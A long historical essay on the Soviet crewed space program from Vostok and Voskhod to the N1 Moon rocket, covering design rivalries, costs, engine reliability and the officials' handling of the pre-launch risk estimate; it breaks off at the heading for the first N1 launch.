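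The public did not hear that the temperature in Nikolayev's cabin had fallen from 27 to 13 degrees Celsius, and in Popovich's to 10. On the evening of 14 August, Khrushchev and Frol Kozlov, a senior party secretary, telephoned the head of the State Commission. To avoid offending Popovich, they suggested that he stay up for a fourth day, like Nikolayev. The commission agreed, although Kamanin, Gagarin and others objected.

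The next morning Popovich reported that he was observing a thunderstorm. Foreigners could listen to the radio link, so the crews used coded phrases, and this one meant severe motion sickness. When the controllers questioned him, he truthfully said he had meant a real thunderstorm, but Kamanin and Gagarin suspected he was hiding an illness. With the cabin still getting colder, the commission brought him down that day. Both ships fired their braking engines within six minutes of each other.

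### Valentina Tereshkova

Kamanin predicted in 1961 that a woman's flight would be a political success, and five women trained for it during 1962. The civilian officials in charge were less interested. In January 1963 Leonid Smirnov, who ran the state committee responsible for the space industry, wanted to use one Vostok for the woman and send the other available ship to a museum. Air force commanders lobbied against this. In March they and Korolev met Kozlov, who asked why the flight was necessary at all. The Central Committee then approved a joint flight by a man and a woman for August at the earliest. Korolev's engineers found that both ships would exceed their design life in June, so the officials made the flight earlier.

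Kamanin considered Valentina Ponomareva the most talented of the women and the best prepared in theory, but he also thought her arrogant and disapproved of her drinking and smoking. Keldysh supported her, but Kamanin and Korolev preferred Valentina Tereshkova, whom Kamanin described as "a Gagarin in a skirt". Because the flight would be so heavily publicized, Tereshkova's manner counted for more than Ponomareva's theoretical knowledge.

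Valery Bykovsky took off in Vostok 5 on 14 June, and Tereshkova followed in Vostok 6 two days later. TASS was to describe her as a civilian, though the air force had made her a junior lieutenant. The rocket had left Bykovsky in a lower orbit than planned, so he came home after five days rather than eight, but his flight was still a record.

Tereshkova felt ill during her first orbits, and the State Commission discussed ending her flight early. She also failed at first to turn the ship by hand, which she would have had to do before re-entry if the automatic system broke down. According to Kamanin's diary, she managed it on her last day after controllers sent instructions, but other accounts say she never did. Her flight used the same type of ship as earlier flights and tested very little that was new.

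### How three men fitted into Voskhod 1

The true successor to Vostok was Soyuz, a three-seat ship designed to dock with other craft. A decree of December 1963 called for test flights within a year, but nobody considered this realistic. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod*, Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, heard from his engineers that not even a porcupine could fly on Soyuz in 1964. The Americans expected to fly Gemini, their two-man ship, before Soyuz was ready. The Soviets therefore rebuilt four unfinished Vostoks for three men and renamed them Voskhod, or "sunrise". This work delayed Soyuz further.

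The capsule was still a sphere 2.3 meters across, designed for one man in an ejection seat. Engineers could not fit more of these seats, because each needed its own hatch and another large hole would have weakened the wall. They considered a capsule that would split apart around the crew in an emergency, but eventually removed the seat and installed three couches at right angles to its old position, with the middle one slightly higher to make room for the men's shoulders. They left the control panel and sighting window in place, so the pilot had to look up and to one side to use them.

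The Voskhod crew had no room for pressure suits and flew in light clothing, so a cabin leak could have killed them. Korolev accepted this risk because no Vostok had ever lost pressure. The lack of ejection seats was at least as serious, because a Vostok pilot could have used one to escape from a failing rocket. The Voskhod crew had no way to escape during the final countdown or the first 40 to 50 seconds of flight. After that, their chances were comparable to a Vostok pilot's, according to the spaceflight history site Drew Ex Machina.

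Without the ejection seat, the men also had to land inside the capsule. Two parachutes slowed it to 8 to 10 meters per second, and a solid-fuel rocket on the parachute lines fired just above the ground to remove most of the remaining speed.

The engineers also added a second braking rocket. A Vostok pilot whose braking rocket failed could wait up to ten days for the thin upper air to bring his ship down, but Voskhod could not carry enough supplies to keep three men alive that long. All this made the ship heavier. Drew Ex Machina gives its weight as 5,320 kilograms, about 600 more than Vostok, while Anatoly Zak, who runs RussianSpaceWeb, gives 5.7 tons. The heavier ship needed a more powerful version of the R-7 rocket that had first flown in November 1963, carrying a reconnaissance satellite.

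Testing for Voskhod was brief. On 6 September 1964 a capsule crashed in a drop test because, according to Drew Ex Machina, its parachute failed to open. A second drop test succeeded on 5 October, and the next day an empty Voskhod went into orbit under the cover name Kosmos 47.

Vladimir Komarov, Feoktistov and a doctor, Boris Yegorov, took off on 12 October. Korolev had promised to press for an engineer's seat on the crew if Feoktistov could solve the design problem. On the way up the launch tower, Feoktistov noticed a large heap of wreckage from earlier rocket accidents. The three men landed after 24 hours and 17 minutes. Drew Ex Machina reports that they hardly felt the landing, but Feoktistov remembered sparks flying from their eyes. According to Mann's *Voskhod program*, the capsule then rolled over and left them hanging from their belts.

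People abroad learned that Voskhod carried three men, but not what its designers had removed to make room for them. The Americans were going from one seat in Mercury to two in Gemini and three in Apollo, and each spacecraft could do much more than the one before. Anyone who judged the Soviet program by that sequence would have thought Voskhod was comparable to Apollo.

| | Voskhod 1 | Gemini | Apollo |
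|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| First flight with a crew | October 1964 | March 1965 | October 1968 |
| Intended use | A one-day flight in orbit | Flights of up to two weeks, to practice for Apollo | Travel to the Moon and back |
| Able to change orbit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Able to dock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure suits at launch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Escape from a rocket failing at liftoff | None | Ejection seats | A rocket to pull the capsule clear |

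One American official reportedly thought Voskhod was the prototype of a "space cruiser", according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The USSR launches world's first space crew*. Chertok wrote, "We wished it was true." People in the Soviet space industry called the flight a space circus.

### Voskhod 2 and the first spacewalk

NASA had been planning since early 1963 for an astronaut to go outside a Gemini spacecraft in orbit. On an early flight, then scheduled for February 1965, one of the crew was to open the hatch and stand up. In March 1964 Soviet officials asked for more modified Vostoks so that a cosmonaut could go outside first, and the decree of 13 April approved both this and the three-man flight. Korolev had already considered exposing an animal to open space from a Vostok. Siddiqi leaves open whether Korolev added the spacewalk to the program himself or was made to.

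The engineers removed one of the three couches, which left room for two men in spacesuits, and attached an inflatable airlock. Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov took off on 18 March 1965, and about an hour and a half later Leonov floated out on a tether some five meters long. After about ten minutes he felt his hands slipping out of his gloves, because the suit had swollen in the vacuum. It was now too stiff and bulky for him to get back into the airlock, so he opened a valve and let out some of his air.

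The next day, the automatic system for orienting the ship before re-entry failed. The crew turned the ship by hand, which was complicated and very risky, and landed in a snowbound forest far from the planned site. Siddiqi's chapter in Andrews and Siddiqi puts the error at nearly 400 kilometers, while Mann puts it at 600 miles, more than twice as far. The two men spent two nights in the forest without winter clothing. Helicopters dropped supplies, but the rescuers had to cover the last nine kilometers through chest-deep snow.

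Afterwards officials argued about how much to admit. They had the cosmonauts rehearse answers to sixty possible questions, and at the press conference the two men kept to generalities and half-truths. Belyayev said the crew had been delighted to steer by hand, presenting the failure of the automatic system as a welcome chance for the pilots to show their skill. Reporters therefore learned about the failure but not the full extent of the danger.

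### Did Khrushchev order the firsts?

In the popular story about Voskhod, Khrushchev heard about the American plans for Gemini and Apollo, telephoned Korolev and demanded a three-man flight. Korolev called it absolutely impossible, Khrushchev insisted, and Korolev promised to think about it. Mishin told a short version of this story in 1990, and another engineer at OKB-1 claimed to have been in Korolev's office during the call.

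The best evidence from the time is Kamanin's diary. On 5 February 1964 he wrote that Korolev had received an order the day before to stop work on further Vostoks and use the four available ships for a three-man flight that year. Kamanin had never seen Korolev so bewildered. Kamanin called the order a high-level decision but did not name Khrushchev. In March he listed Ustinov, Smirnov, Keldysh and Korolev himself as the initiators of the three-seat ship.

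Other evidence suggests that Korolev had the idea first. He may have been considering a three-seat Vostok as early as February 1963. Feoktistov recalled that Korolev was the first to ask him about putting two or three people in the capsule. Zak notes that the popular story does not explain why Khrushchev asked for three men rather than four or five, and concludes that Khrushchev must already have heard from Korolev what was possible. Khrushchev's son Sergei also told Siddiqi in 1996 that the idea was Korolev's and that his father cared little about the American plans, though Sergei had an obvious interest in defending his father.

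The order of events can reconcile much of this. Zak writes in *World's first space crew flies riskiest mission ever!* that Korolev asked for eight more Vostok flights on 30 January 1964 and Smirnov refused on 1 February. By Kamanin's account, the order for a three-man flight came on 4 February, and on 8 February Korolev sent Smirnov a proposal for one. Korolev could well have raised the idea earlier, preferred to fly more Vostoks, and been dismayed when the officials approved only the three-man flight.

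Siddiqi thinks someone in the party or government more than likely gave Korolev an order, but he sees only a weak case that it was Khrushchev. He suggests it could have been Brezhnev, then the party secretary for the defense industry and space, or someone lower down, and that only the minutes of the leadership's meetings could settle the question. Zak gives Korolev a larger part in starting the project.

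The popular story has also come to be told with more certainty. Mann quotes Siddiqi as writing that Khrushchev contacted Korolev and ordered the conversion, but omits the start of the sentence, where Siddiqi attributes this to "most accounts from this period". Mann does add that the order may have come from someone else.

Khrushchev gave orders about some of the flights. He set the deadline for Sputnik 2 and, if Kamanin was right, demanded a quick response to Glenn's flight, though no launch followed for almost six months. More often he encouraged what others proposed, as when Korolev suggested launching a dog. Siddiqi finds that most Soviet space projects began with a short proposal from a powerful chief designer, and he describes Korolev's desire to be first as almost pathological.

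Khrushchev exploited the successes whether or not he had asked for them. He spoke to cosmonauts in orbit, appeared with them on Red Square and received one of the state's highest honors after Gagarin's flight. He telephoned the Voskhod crew from his holiday on the Black Sea, but had lost power by the time they reached Moscow. Leonov's spacewalk took place five months later, under Brezhnev, and officials hid its failures in the same way.

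### What the flights demonstrated

The early Soviet lead in human spaceflight was real. By June 1963 Soviet cosmonauts had spent 16 days in space on six flights, while American astronauts had spent just over two days on the same number. The Soviets could put a ship of nearly five tons into orbit, keep a person alive in it for five days and bring him back. They had launched two crewed ships from one pad on successive days, accurately enough that the ships passed within a few kilometers of each other. Leonov's flight showed that an inflatable airlock worked and that a person could work outside a ship, though his suit needed improvement.

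The flights gave outsiders much less evidence about safety. Voskhod 1 landed its crew alive, but outsiders could not tell from that one success how likely the crew had been to die. None of the flights showed that a Soviet crew could change orbit, dock with another ship or stay in space for the week or more a trip to the Moon would take. The rockets were all versions of the R-7, which was far too small for a Moon landing.

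Gemini tested most of these skills. Ten American crews flew Gemini missions between March 1965 and November 1966. Among them, they changed orbits, met and docked with other craft, and stayed in space for up to two weeks. The Soviets launched no one between Voskhod 2 and Komarov's fatal flight in Soyuz 1 in April 1967.

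## Rival designers and the late decision to go to the Moon

A Moon landing needed a rocket several times heavier than the R-7. Korolev was already considering one with a launch mass of 1,100 tons in 1956. In June 1960 the government told his bureau to build a rocket of 1,000 to 2,000 tons that could put 60 to 80 tons into orbit, and this became the N1. Nobody had yet decided to send people to the Moon with it. The decree mentioned a "heavy interplanetary ship". To get the decree approved, Korolev and his colleagues had added space battle stations, reconnaissance and attacks on enemy satellites, none of which the armed forces had asked for.

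In *Fighting Each Other*, Siddiqi describes the Soviet space program as closer to a market than to the central control that Western scholars such as Loren Graham treated as a defining feature of Soviet science. The state owned every design bureau and factory, so on paper it was well placed to concentrate on such a project. But chief designers sent competing proposals to the Military-Industrial Commission, exaggerated what their rockets could do and promised early delivery. Most of the commission's officials were veterans of the missile industry who could judge a missile but knew little about spacecraft. They also feared offending a designer's patrons in the party, so they often approved several proposals for the same purpose.

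### The quarrel over propellants

The worst conflict over the N1 was about its propellants, the fuel and the oxidizer that burns it. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which have a high specific impulse (the change in momentum per unit of propellant) and so let a rocket lift more. But liquid oxygen boils above about −183 degrees Celsius. Glushko wanted UDMH (unsymmetrical dimethyl hydrazine) as the fuel and nitrogen tetroxide as the oxidizer. Both are poisonous, but they stay liquid near room temperature, so a missile can stand fueled and ready for a long time.

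Glushko had preferred storable propellants in the 1930s and turned to oxygen after the war, when Soviet engineers were copying the German V-2. His last attempt at a powerful single-chamber oxygen engine failed in the early 1950s, as one model after another exploded on the test stand. By the early 1960s the missile troops wanted weapons they could fire at short notice, and Glushko's bureau won all the main contracts for these missiles' first-stage engines. If the N1 used similar engines, the same work would serve both the missiles and the N1.

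Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*, attributes Glushko's stubbornness to his missile work and to the offense he took when Korolev invited aircraft-engine bureaus into the rocket business. He rejects the explanation, given by some people, that Glushko envied Korolev. In November 1959 Korolev had asked Brezhnev to take Glushko off a new missile, the R-9, and give the engines to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau built turboprops for bombers. The ministry refused and forbade Korolev to test any engine but Glushko's for the R-9.

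In July 1962 a commission under Keldysh spent two weeks reviewing the N1 on Khrushchev's orders. Glushko had set out his case in letters over the previous months, and Korolev presented his at the meetings.

Glushko's argument was weakest on lifting power. He argued that oxygen tanks would need heavy insulation, which would reduce the payload. Korolev's engineers had calculated that oxygen and kerosene would still lift more. Glushko replied that if this was so, the N1 must have the wrong layout for a heavy rocket.

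The two men also priced the same chemicals differently, in part because Korolev added overheads to the cost of both oxidizers.

| Propellant | Glushko's price (rubles per ton) | Korolev's price (rubles per ton) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid oxygen | 41 | 110.2 |
| Kerosene | 39 | 79.6 |
| Nitrogen tetroxide | 55 | 181.4 |
| UDMH | 1,800 | 2,142.6 |

Glushko conceded that oxygen and kerosene were eight times cheaper than his propellants, but claimed that the difference was small once the cost of supercooling the oxygen was included. Korolev answered that industry had already developed the cooling equipment for the R-9. He estimated the initial investment at 8.1 million rubles for his propellants and 18.9 million for Glushko's, and the cost of later launches at 0.25 million against 2 million. Glushko's nitrogen tetroxide also needed temperature control, because it is liquid only between −11 and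 21.5 degrees, and the launch site in Kazakhstan was far colder in winter and hotter in summer.

On safety, Korolev pointed out that launch crews handling Glushko's propellants would need masks, special suits and equipment to neutralize the waste. Glushko replied that these propellants had poisoned nobody who followed the rules. He said that oxygen engines had leaked dangerously while engines with storable propellants had not, and that his propellants could explode only if both liquids leaked. The R-16 that exploded in 1960 used storable propellants, and many of the victims died from exposure to them. Glushko's exception for people who broke the rules arguably covers that accident, but the rules gave little protection because a marshal could ignore them.

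Glushko's best argument was that propellants that ignite on contact need no ignition system, while the N1's first stage was to have 24 engines firing together. Large oxygen engines were also prone to rapid oscillations that could destroy them, as he knew from his own failures. Korolev's engineers admitted that ordinary oxygen engines had this problem, but proposed using staged-combustion engines instead. Rocket engines commonly burn some propellant just to drive the pumps and then discard the gas. In a staged-combustion engine, the gas flows into the main chamber and burns there. This wastes less propellant, and the engineers argued that it would also prevent the destructive oscillations. American engineers thought such engines were beyond the technology of the time. Korolev's bureau had built only small ones, so his answer to Glushko depended on engines that Kuznetsov was still developing.

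The commission voted unanimously for oxygen and kerosene as the propellants and Kuznetsov as the engine designer. The reasons it listed were lifting power, cost and safety, and did not include combustion. On cost, it accepted Korolev's prices over Glushko's.

Glushko demanded that Korolev redesign the N1 around storable propellants and refused to build oxygen engines for it. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace, but he recalled in his memoirs that "nothing came of our meeting." The N1, the largest rocket the country had attempted, would therefore use engines from Kuznetsov's bureau, which had never flown a rocket engine. Kuznetsov also struggled to get time on test stands, because Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the country's main test site.

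Siddiqi thinks the break with Glushko doomed the N1. The choice of propellants was reasonable for a rocket that would never have to stand ready for war, and most of the harm came from losing the country's most experienced builder of large engines. Glushko's later conduct supports this reading, since he immediately proposed a series of giant rockets that burned oxygen and kerosene when he took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974.

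### Rival rockets and an indifferent military

Glushko could defy the commission because the missile troops depended on his engines. He also had other customers. In April 1961, without telling Korolev, he had offered the engines he was planning for the N1 to Mikhail Yangel, the designer of the R-16, for a competing heavy rocket, the R-46. The government never approved the R-46, and in 1962 Glushko promoted another Yangel rocket, the R-56, as a better choice than the N1. Vick, Berman and Lindborg (1997) write in *Model of the Soviet's R-56 Rocket* that the R-56's first two stages came from the R-46, which they describe as a "super ICBM".

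The R-56 was smaller than the N1, and a landing with it would have taken two launches and a docking in orbit. In 1965 Yangel suggested that the bureaus stop fighting and divide the work, with Yangel building the rocket, Korolev the crewed spacecraft, and Vladimir Chelomei the uncrewed spacecraft. The other chief designers objected to the two launches, and the proposal failed. Yangel did agree to build the engine stage of the lander that would fly on the N1.

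Chelomei was a more serious rival. He had been winning defense contracts since about 1959, and many people thought Khrushchev favored him because Khrushchev's son Sergei worked for Chelomei as a senior engineer. Chelomei's large rocket, the UR-500, later known as Proton, used the storable-propellant engines that Glushko had first offered for the N1. In late 1963 Chelomei's bureau began work on the LK-1, a ship designed to carry one cosmonaut around the Moon and back without landing.

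Chelomei also wanted to replace the N1. Around 1964 he began work on a still larger rocket, the UR-700. According to RussianSpaceWeb, eight boosters would have surrounded a second stage made of three modules, and the rocket would have sent its crew straight to the lunar surface. In both the American and N1 plans, a small lander would leave a mother ship in lunar orbit and later return to it. Chelomei's direct flight avoided that difficult rendezvous but required a much more powerful rocket. He and Glushko proposed the UR-700 to the government in October 1965.

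More than 500 organizations were by then working on the N1, and a review that year had rejected Glushko's latest request to change its engines. Keldysh had told him in 1964 that "the arguments over this issue are just a waste of time." The government nevertheless funded Chelomei and Glushko's UR-700 and did not drop it until 1968. In 1966 the Military-Industrial Commission tried to restrain the designers by requiring a detailed technical plan for each new weapon before anyone lobbied the leadership. But the leadership still had trouble choosing, and when Chelomei and Yangel offered similar missiles in the late 1960s, Brezhnev funded both.

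The armed forces, as the program's main customer, might have forced a choice between the rival designers, but they did not want a Moon rocket from any of them. At a meeting in September 1960, Major General Aleksandr Mrykin, who bought equipment for the missile troops, asked what military use a 75-ton spaceship could have. Several decrees ordered the missile troops to propose uses for the N1, but they never produced a requirement. Korolev had to invent uses himself, including a belt of hundreds of satellites to watch the enemy and defend Soviet territory, and he admitted in a letter that some of his ideas might seem "somewhat fantastic".

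In January 1965, five months after the government had ordered a Moon landing, the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told air force officials, "We cannot afford to and will not build super powerful space launch vehicles." When his successor, Andrei Grechko, was asked for help, he replied, "I won't give you personnel. I won't give you money." He added that he was against flights to the Moon in general.

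### The decree of August 1964

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing on 25 May 1961. Twelve days earlier, the Soviet government had ordered Korolev to finish the N1 by 1965, but the decree concerned space projects for defense. Soviet leaders did not immediately respond to Kennedy. Their cosmonauts were ahead, and neither Korolev nor Ustinov believed the Americans were serious. The government also had more pressing needs at home and wanted to catch up with the United States in nuclear missiles.

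American news reports about the Apollo landing program had changed Korolev's mind by 1963. That July he listed his aims for the N1 and for the first time put the Moon ahead of the planets and a space station. The government hesitated for another year. Khrushchev approved a landing in a meeting with Korolev at the Kremlin, and the formal decree followed on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Siddiqi published the decree's details in *A secret uncovered* in 2004, from a draft he had found in a Moscow archive.

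Before the decree, Khrushchev had publicly denied that the country had a program to send people to the Moon. His denial was closer to the truth than it later appeared, because his government was paying for a rocket that might reach the Moon but had not approved a landing. Chertok thinks that funding the rocket before approving a landing led to the program's first design error. The designers had settled on 80 tons as the largest payload they dared to promise, when they should have worked out what a landing required. In 1964 they decided to attempt the landing with one N1 instead of three, and then had to raise the rocket's payload from 75 tons to 93.

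Seven men signed the letter that asked the party leadership for the decree. Four were industrial managers, and the others were Keldysh, Korolev and Chelomei. Neither Glushko nor Yangel signed. The plan covered fourteen space projects for 1965 to 1970 and divided the four Moon projects between Korolev and Chelomei.

| Moon project | Bureau | Rocket | Target | Forecast cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
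| Uncrewed landers | Korolev's | A version of the R-7 | 1965 | 130 million rubles | Luna 9 landed in early 1966 |
| A satellite to photograph the Moon | Chelomei's | UR-500 | 1966 | 400 million rubles, shared with the flight around the Moon | Officials dropped it after Khrushchev's fall |
| A crewed flight around the Moon | Chelomei's | UR-500 | 1965–66 | Included in the 400 million above | Korolev's bureau took it over, but no crew flew |
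| A crewed landing | Korolev's | N1 | 1967–68 | 700 million rubles | Every N1 failed, and no crew flew |

Even the decree that made the Moon the country's main goal in space created two crewed projects, with different ships, rockets and propellants. The landing date was also unrealistic, since Korolev had only three or four years and Kennedy had given NASA more than eight.

Khrushchev, Chelomei's protector, lost power ten weeks later. On 28 October the Military-Industrial Commission ordered a review of the UR-500, again under Keldysh, and by the end of the year officials had cancelled several of Chelomei's other projects. The UR-500 survived the review, and work on the LK-1 continued. Leonid Smirnov, who now chaired the commission, later told Korolev and Chelomei to find a way to unify the two crewed Moon ships. Siddiqi recounts that the minister for the missile and space industry, Sergei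 Afanasyev, responded by setting up another commission.

In October 1965 Korolev won back from Chelomei the project to send a crew around the Moon. He proposed to replace the LK-1 with the L1, a stripped-down Soyuz that would fly on Chelomei's rocket. Korolev's bureau now ran both crewed lunar projects, but they still used separate ships and rockets. The L1 flew twelve times between 1967 and 1970, mostly under the name Zond. Several of these ships went around the Moon, but officials never judged the L1 safe enough for a crew.

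Korolev died three months after regaining control. Mishin, his successor, inherited the N1, the L1 and the Soyuz, along with the feud over propellants, in which he had taken Korolev's side. When Glushko announced that he would test fluorine engines on the Gulf of Finland, Mishin raged that Glushko could poison Leningrad. Glushko kept writing to the government to condemn Kuznetsov's engines. After one failed on the ground, he called it unfit for the N1.

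### What the Moon program cost

The forecasts in the 1964 decree totaled 1.23 billion rubles for all four Moon projects. By January 1973, the N1 and its lunar ships alone had cost 2.4 billion. Siddiqi compares these totals and concludes that the planners underestimated the cost by nearly half. The error was probably worse, because the forecast for the landing was only 700 million rubles. The comparison is inexact because the later total may include money spent on the N1 before 1965. Siddiqi suspects that designers kept the estimates low because the party, the government and above all the military had little enthusiasm for civilian space projects.

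Comparisons with Apollo are even rougher. The official exchange rate was about one dollar to the ruble, but it did not reflect what Soviet industry could buy with the money. Siddiqi uses three dollars to the ruble, a rate based on American calculations from the 1960s, and calls the results extremely rough. At that rate, the N1 and its ships had cost about $7.2 billion by 1973. In his introduction to Chertok's memoir, he cites estimates of 4 to 4.5 billion rubles for the whole Moon program, or $12 billion to $13.5 billion. Chertok puts the cost of Apollo at about $25 billion.

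By these figures the Soviet Union spent around half as much as the United States. At the official rate it would be less than a fifth as much. The dollar amounts also use prices from different years. At either rate the Soviet program had much less money, and it had to divide that money among competing rockets.

### American news as an argument for money

Soviet designers knew far more about Apollo than American engineers knew about the N1. Chertok recalls reading President Johnson's report to Congress on the space achievements of 1963, which described engine tests and mock-ups of the Apollo ship and its rocket, the Saturn V. He could see from such reports that the Soviet program was at least two years behind by early 1964. The Soviet Union had no powerful engines that burned hydrogen, and no oxygen-kerosene engine with a thrust of around 600 tons.

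Korolev and his colleagues had good information but still engaged in wishful thinking. Soon after Kennedy's assassination, Korolev told them that the Soviet leadership had received information that Johnson meant to spend less on the Moon and more on missiles. They hoped this was true until they read Johnson's report.

Soviet designers used American work to support what they already wanted. During the propellant dispute, Glushko pointed out that the Americans were moving to nitrogen tetroxide in their missiles. Korolev told the Keldysh Commission that 95 percent of American engine work concerned liquid oxygen, and that 19 of the 21 larger American engines used it. The two claims were compatible because the Americans were adopting storable propellants for missiles that had to stand ready, and oxygen for the Saturn rockets, which did not. The commission was choosing engines for a space rocket,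 whereas Glushko's evidence concerned weapons.

Designers also warned that the country would fall behind unless it paid for their own project. Glushko argued for the R-56 this way in March 1962, writing that more delay would leave the Soviet Union even further behind the American Saturn I. Senior officials could seldom check such claims because they had trouble telling projects the American government had approved from journalists' speculation. The N1 had also benefited from alarm about American intentions. In early 1960 Soviet military planners read public statements by Johnson, then a senator, and Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, as calls to militarize space. The designers responded with the seven-year plan centered on the giant rocket.

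## The N1 Moon rocket and its four failed launches

The N1 stood 105 meters tall with its Moon ships on top and measured 17 meters across the base. Fully fueled, it weighed about 2,800 tons, nearly nine-tenths of it kerosene and liquid oxygen, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*. The first stage had 30 engines, which together produced about 4,500 tons of thrust. The second stage had eight engines and the third had four.

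To land on the Moon with a single N1, the designers had to raise its payload from 75 tons to 95 (93 by Chertok's account). They put six more engines inside the original ring of 24, lowered the planned orbit from 300 kilometers to 220, and changed the launch direction to gain more speed from the Earth's rotation. Later rockets were to have bigger tanks, colder and therefore denser propellants, and slightly stronger engines. Much of the gain remained theoretical for years. The first N1 carried about 70 tons. The fourth could lift 90, so engineers had to strip five tons from the Moon ships.

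### Thirty engines and KORD

The N1 had 42 engines, so its designers had to expect some of them to fail. They wanted an automatic system to detect a failing engine and shut it down before it caught fire or exploded. Every outside organization they approached turned the job down because, Chertok recalls, it carried a heavy responsibility and no prospect of credit. His own engineers built the system, which they called KORD.

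KORD took four measurements on each engine: the pressure in the combustion chamber, the speed of the turbopump that forces propellant into the chamber, the temperature of the gas leaving the pump's turbine, and rapid pressure changes in the gas generator, a small burner that drives the pump. If any measurement passed a limit set by Kuznetsov's engine bureau, KORD signaled the rocket's control system to shut that engine down. On the first stage, the control system also shut down the engine directly opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The remaining engines then ran harder and for longer. The first stage had enough spare thrust to lose two such pairs at liftoff and still complete its part of the flight.

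A short calculation shows why the designers wanted this. If each engine has probability *p* of running properly for as long as it has to, and the engines fail independently, all 30 run properly with probability *p*³⁰. For *p* = 0.99 this is about 74 percent, so even with very good engines, at least one would fail on about a quarter of flights. The American Saturn V had five engines on its first stage, and with the same *p* all five would run properly on about 95 percent of flights.

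Now suppose the stage can lose up to two of its 15 opposite pairs. Each pair is intact with probability *p*², and the chance of losing at most two is the sum of C(15, *k*)(1 − *p*²)ᵏ(*p*²)¹⁵⁻ᵏ for *k* = 0, 1 and 2, where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs from 15.

| Reliability of one engine | All 30 engines run | At most two pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21% | 83% |
| 0.98 | 55% | 98% |
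| 0.99 | 74% | 99.7% |
| 0.999 | 97% | Over 99.99% |

On these figures, KORD could make a reliable stage out of mediocre engines. But the last column assumes that a failing engine shuts down without exploding and that one failure never causes another, and neither was true of the N1. During ground tests in Kuybyshev, where Kuznetsov had his bureau, an engine blew up before KORD could detect a fault. If one failure in three were an explosion that wrecked the neighboring engines, then with *p* = 0.99 about one flight in ten would end that way, however much spare thrust the stage had.

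The engines also shared KORD, the power supply and the wiring, and a fault in any of these was worse still because it could stop all 30 engines at once. If that happened on one flight in five, no number of spare engines could raise the stage's reliability above 80 percent. Glushko, who sat on the commission that reviewed the engines in 1967, said that no monitoring system could heal "rotten engines". He had a grudge against the project, but he was right that monitoring could not solve the problem of engines that exploded.

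### Why nobody fired the whole first stage

Engineers could have looked for such faults by bolting a complete first stage to the ground and running its engines together, with the same wiring and power supply as in flight. They fired the second stage's eight engines together, and they fired the third stage as well. But Korolev's plan for the N1 did not include a test stand for the first stage. Leonid Voskresensky, his deputy for testing, argued with him about it. Chertok and other colleagues sympathized with Voskresensky but did not dare to say so publicly.

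Chertok blames economizing for the lack of a test stand. A stand able to hold down 4,500 tons of thrust would have been a major construction project, and the N1 was short of money. In January 1969 Mishin was still complaining that the year's budget paid for making rockets but not for building test facilities. The minister replied that the state planners counted such facilities as capital investment, which came from different funds.

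Habit also played a part, because most of these engineers had learned their trade on missiles and found the faults in a new missile by launching it. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the missile troops, wrote to the minister after the second N1 failure that a new missile needed between 20 and 60 test flights to become reliable. He pointed out that nobody could fly a rocket as large as the N1 that many times, and asked for far more testing on the ground.

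Kuznetsov's engines had a similar weakness. Small explosive charges opened their valves, so an engine could not simply run again after a test firing. The factory instead fired a few engines from each batch and, if they passed, accepted the others untested. A small sample will usually miss a fairly common fault. If one engine in ten is defective, two engines picked at random will both pass 81 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that an engine works at least 99 times in 100, a factory would have to fire about 300 without a failure.

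The N1's electric generators received much better testing. Chertok had proposed the generators, which were driven by compressed gas, as a lighter alternative to batteries. Their developers ignored the ministries' complaints about missed deadlines and ran test units for almost 4,000 hours, though the generators would have to work for only twelve minutes in flight. The generators on the first N1 kept working until the rocket hit the ground. Searchers dug them out of the wreckage, and they restarted after minor repairs. But their current had helped destroy the rocket, because nobody had tested them together with 30 running engines and a fire.

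### The forecast before the first launch

Before the N1's first launch, the industry's main research institute, TsNIIMash, had to estimate the rocket's chance of success. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, the institute's analysts used detailed failure records from 30 Soviet missiles and space rockets and found that the N1 had barely more than a 1 percent chance of completing everything planned for the flight. With the most optimistic assumptions about every stage, the chance rose to 16 percent.

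Mozzhorin, the institute's director, thought it would be political suicide to present these numbers. He told the analysts to exclude every failure caused by poor quality control or operator error, and to count only those whose causes had been unknown beforehand. This produced an estimate of 67 percent, with a margin of error from 38 to 90. The new figure applied only to a rocket built and operated without such mistakes, but the industry that produced the rocket at Tyura-Tam did make them.

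Even 67 percent was too low for the State Commission. Mozzhorin's announcement met with complete silence. Then Nikolai Pilyugin, who was responsible for the control system, said that nobody had the right to approve a launch with such a high chance of failure. He proposed that the commission ignore the historical record, instead of postponing the launch, and ask each senior manager for a personal assurance that his own system would work. Most of the commission agreed, including Mozzhorin, whose institute would no longer be to blame if the rocket failed.

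The managers' assurances were a poor substitute for the estimate. Each manager vouched only for his own equipment and not for how the systems would interact, which is where the first flight went wrong. The managers also had good reason to say yes, because anyone who said no would hold up the whole program.

At the commission's meeting on 9 February 1969, General Aleksandr Kurushin, who commanded the launch site, opposed the launch because the rocket and the ground equipment still had many unsolved problems. The chairman, the minister Sergei Afanasyev, called a break, during which he and other officials pressed Kurushin and his superiors until they agreed to the launch, on condition that the problems be fixed first. The officers who had run the final tests and knew most about the faults did not have to sign the certificate. Two weeks earlier, Keldysh had told a meeting of chief designers that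 the Moon landing should be postponed to 1972. Ivan Serbin, the party official in charge of the defense industry, asked who had given him the right to cancel dates signed by the Central Committee.

Secrecy made this easier. In an open program, reporters, legislators or rival engineers might have asked where the 67 percent came from. In the Soviet program, a few dozen people heard the number, and most of them had a stake in the launch. The original estimate did not reach the people who made the decision. A foreign agent who obtained the commission's papers would also have read 67 percent, and might have trusted the figure because it was secret.

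The bad estimate may not have changed the outcome, though. The civilian members wanted to launch quickly because, without a test stand, they had no other way to find out what was wrong with the rocket. Senior officials also had other sources of information. In June 1969, when Mishin claimed that the equipment for a later N1 was complete, Leonid Smirnov, the head of the Military-Industrial Commission, looked at a briefing paper and replied that a great deal was still missing.

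### The first launch, 21 February 1969

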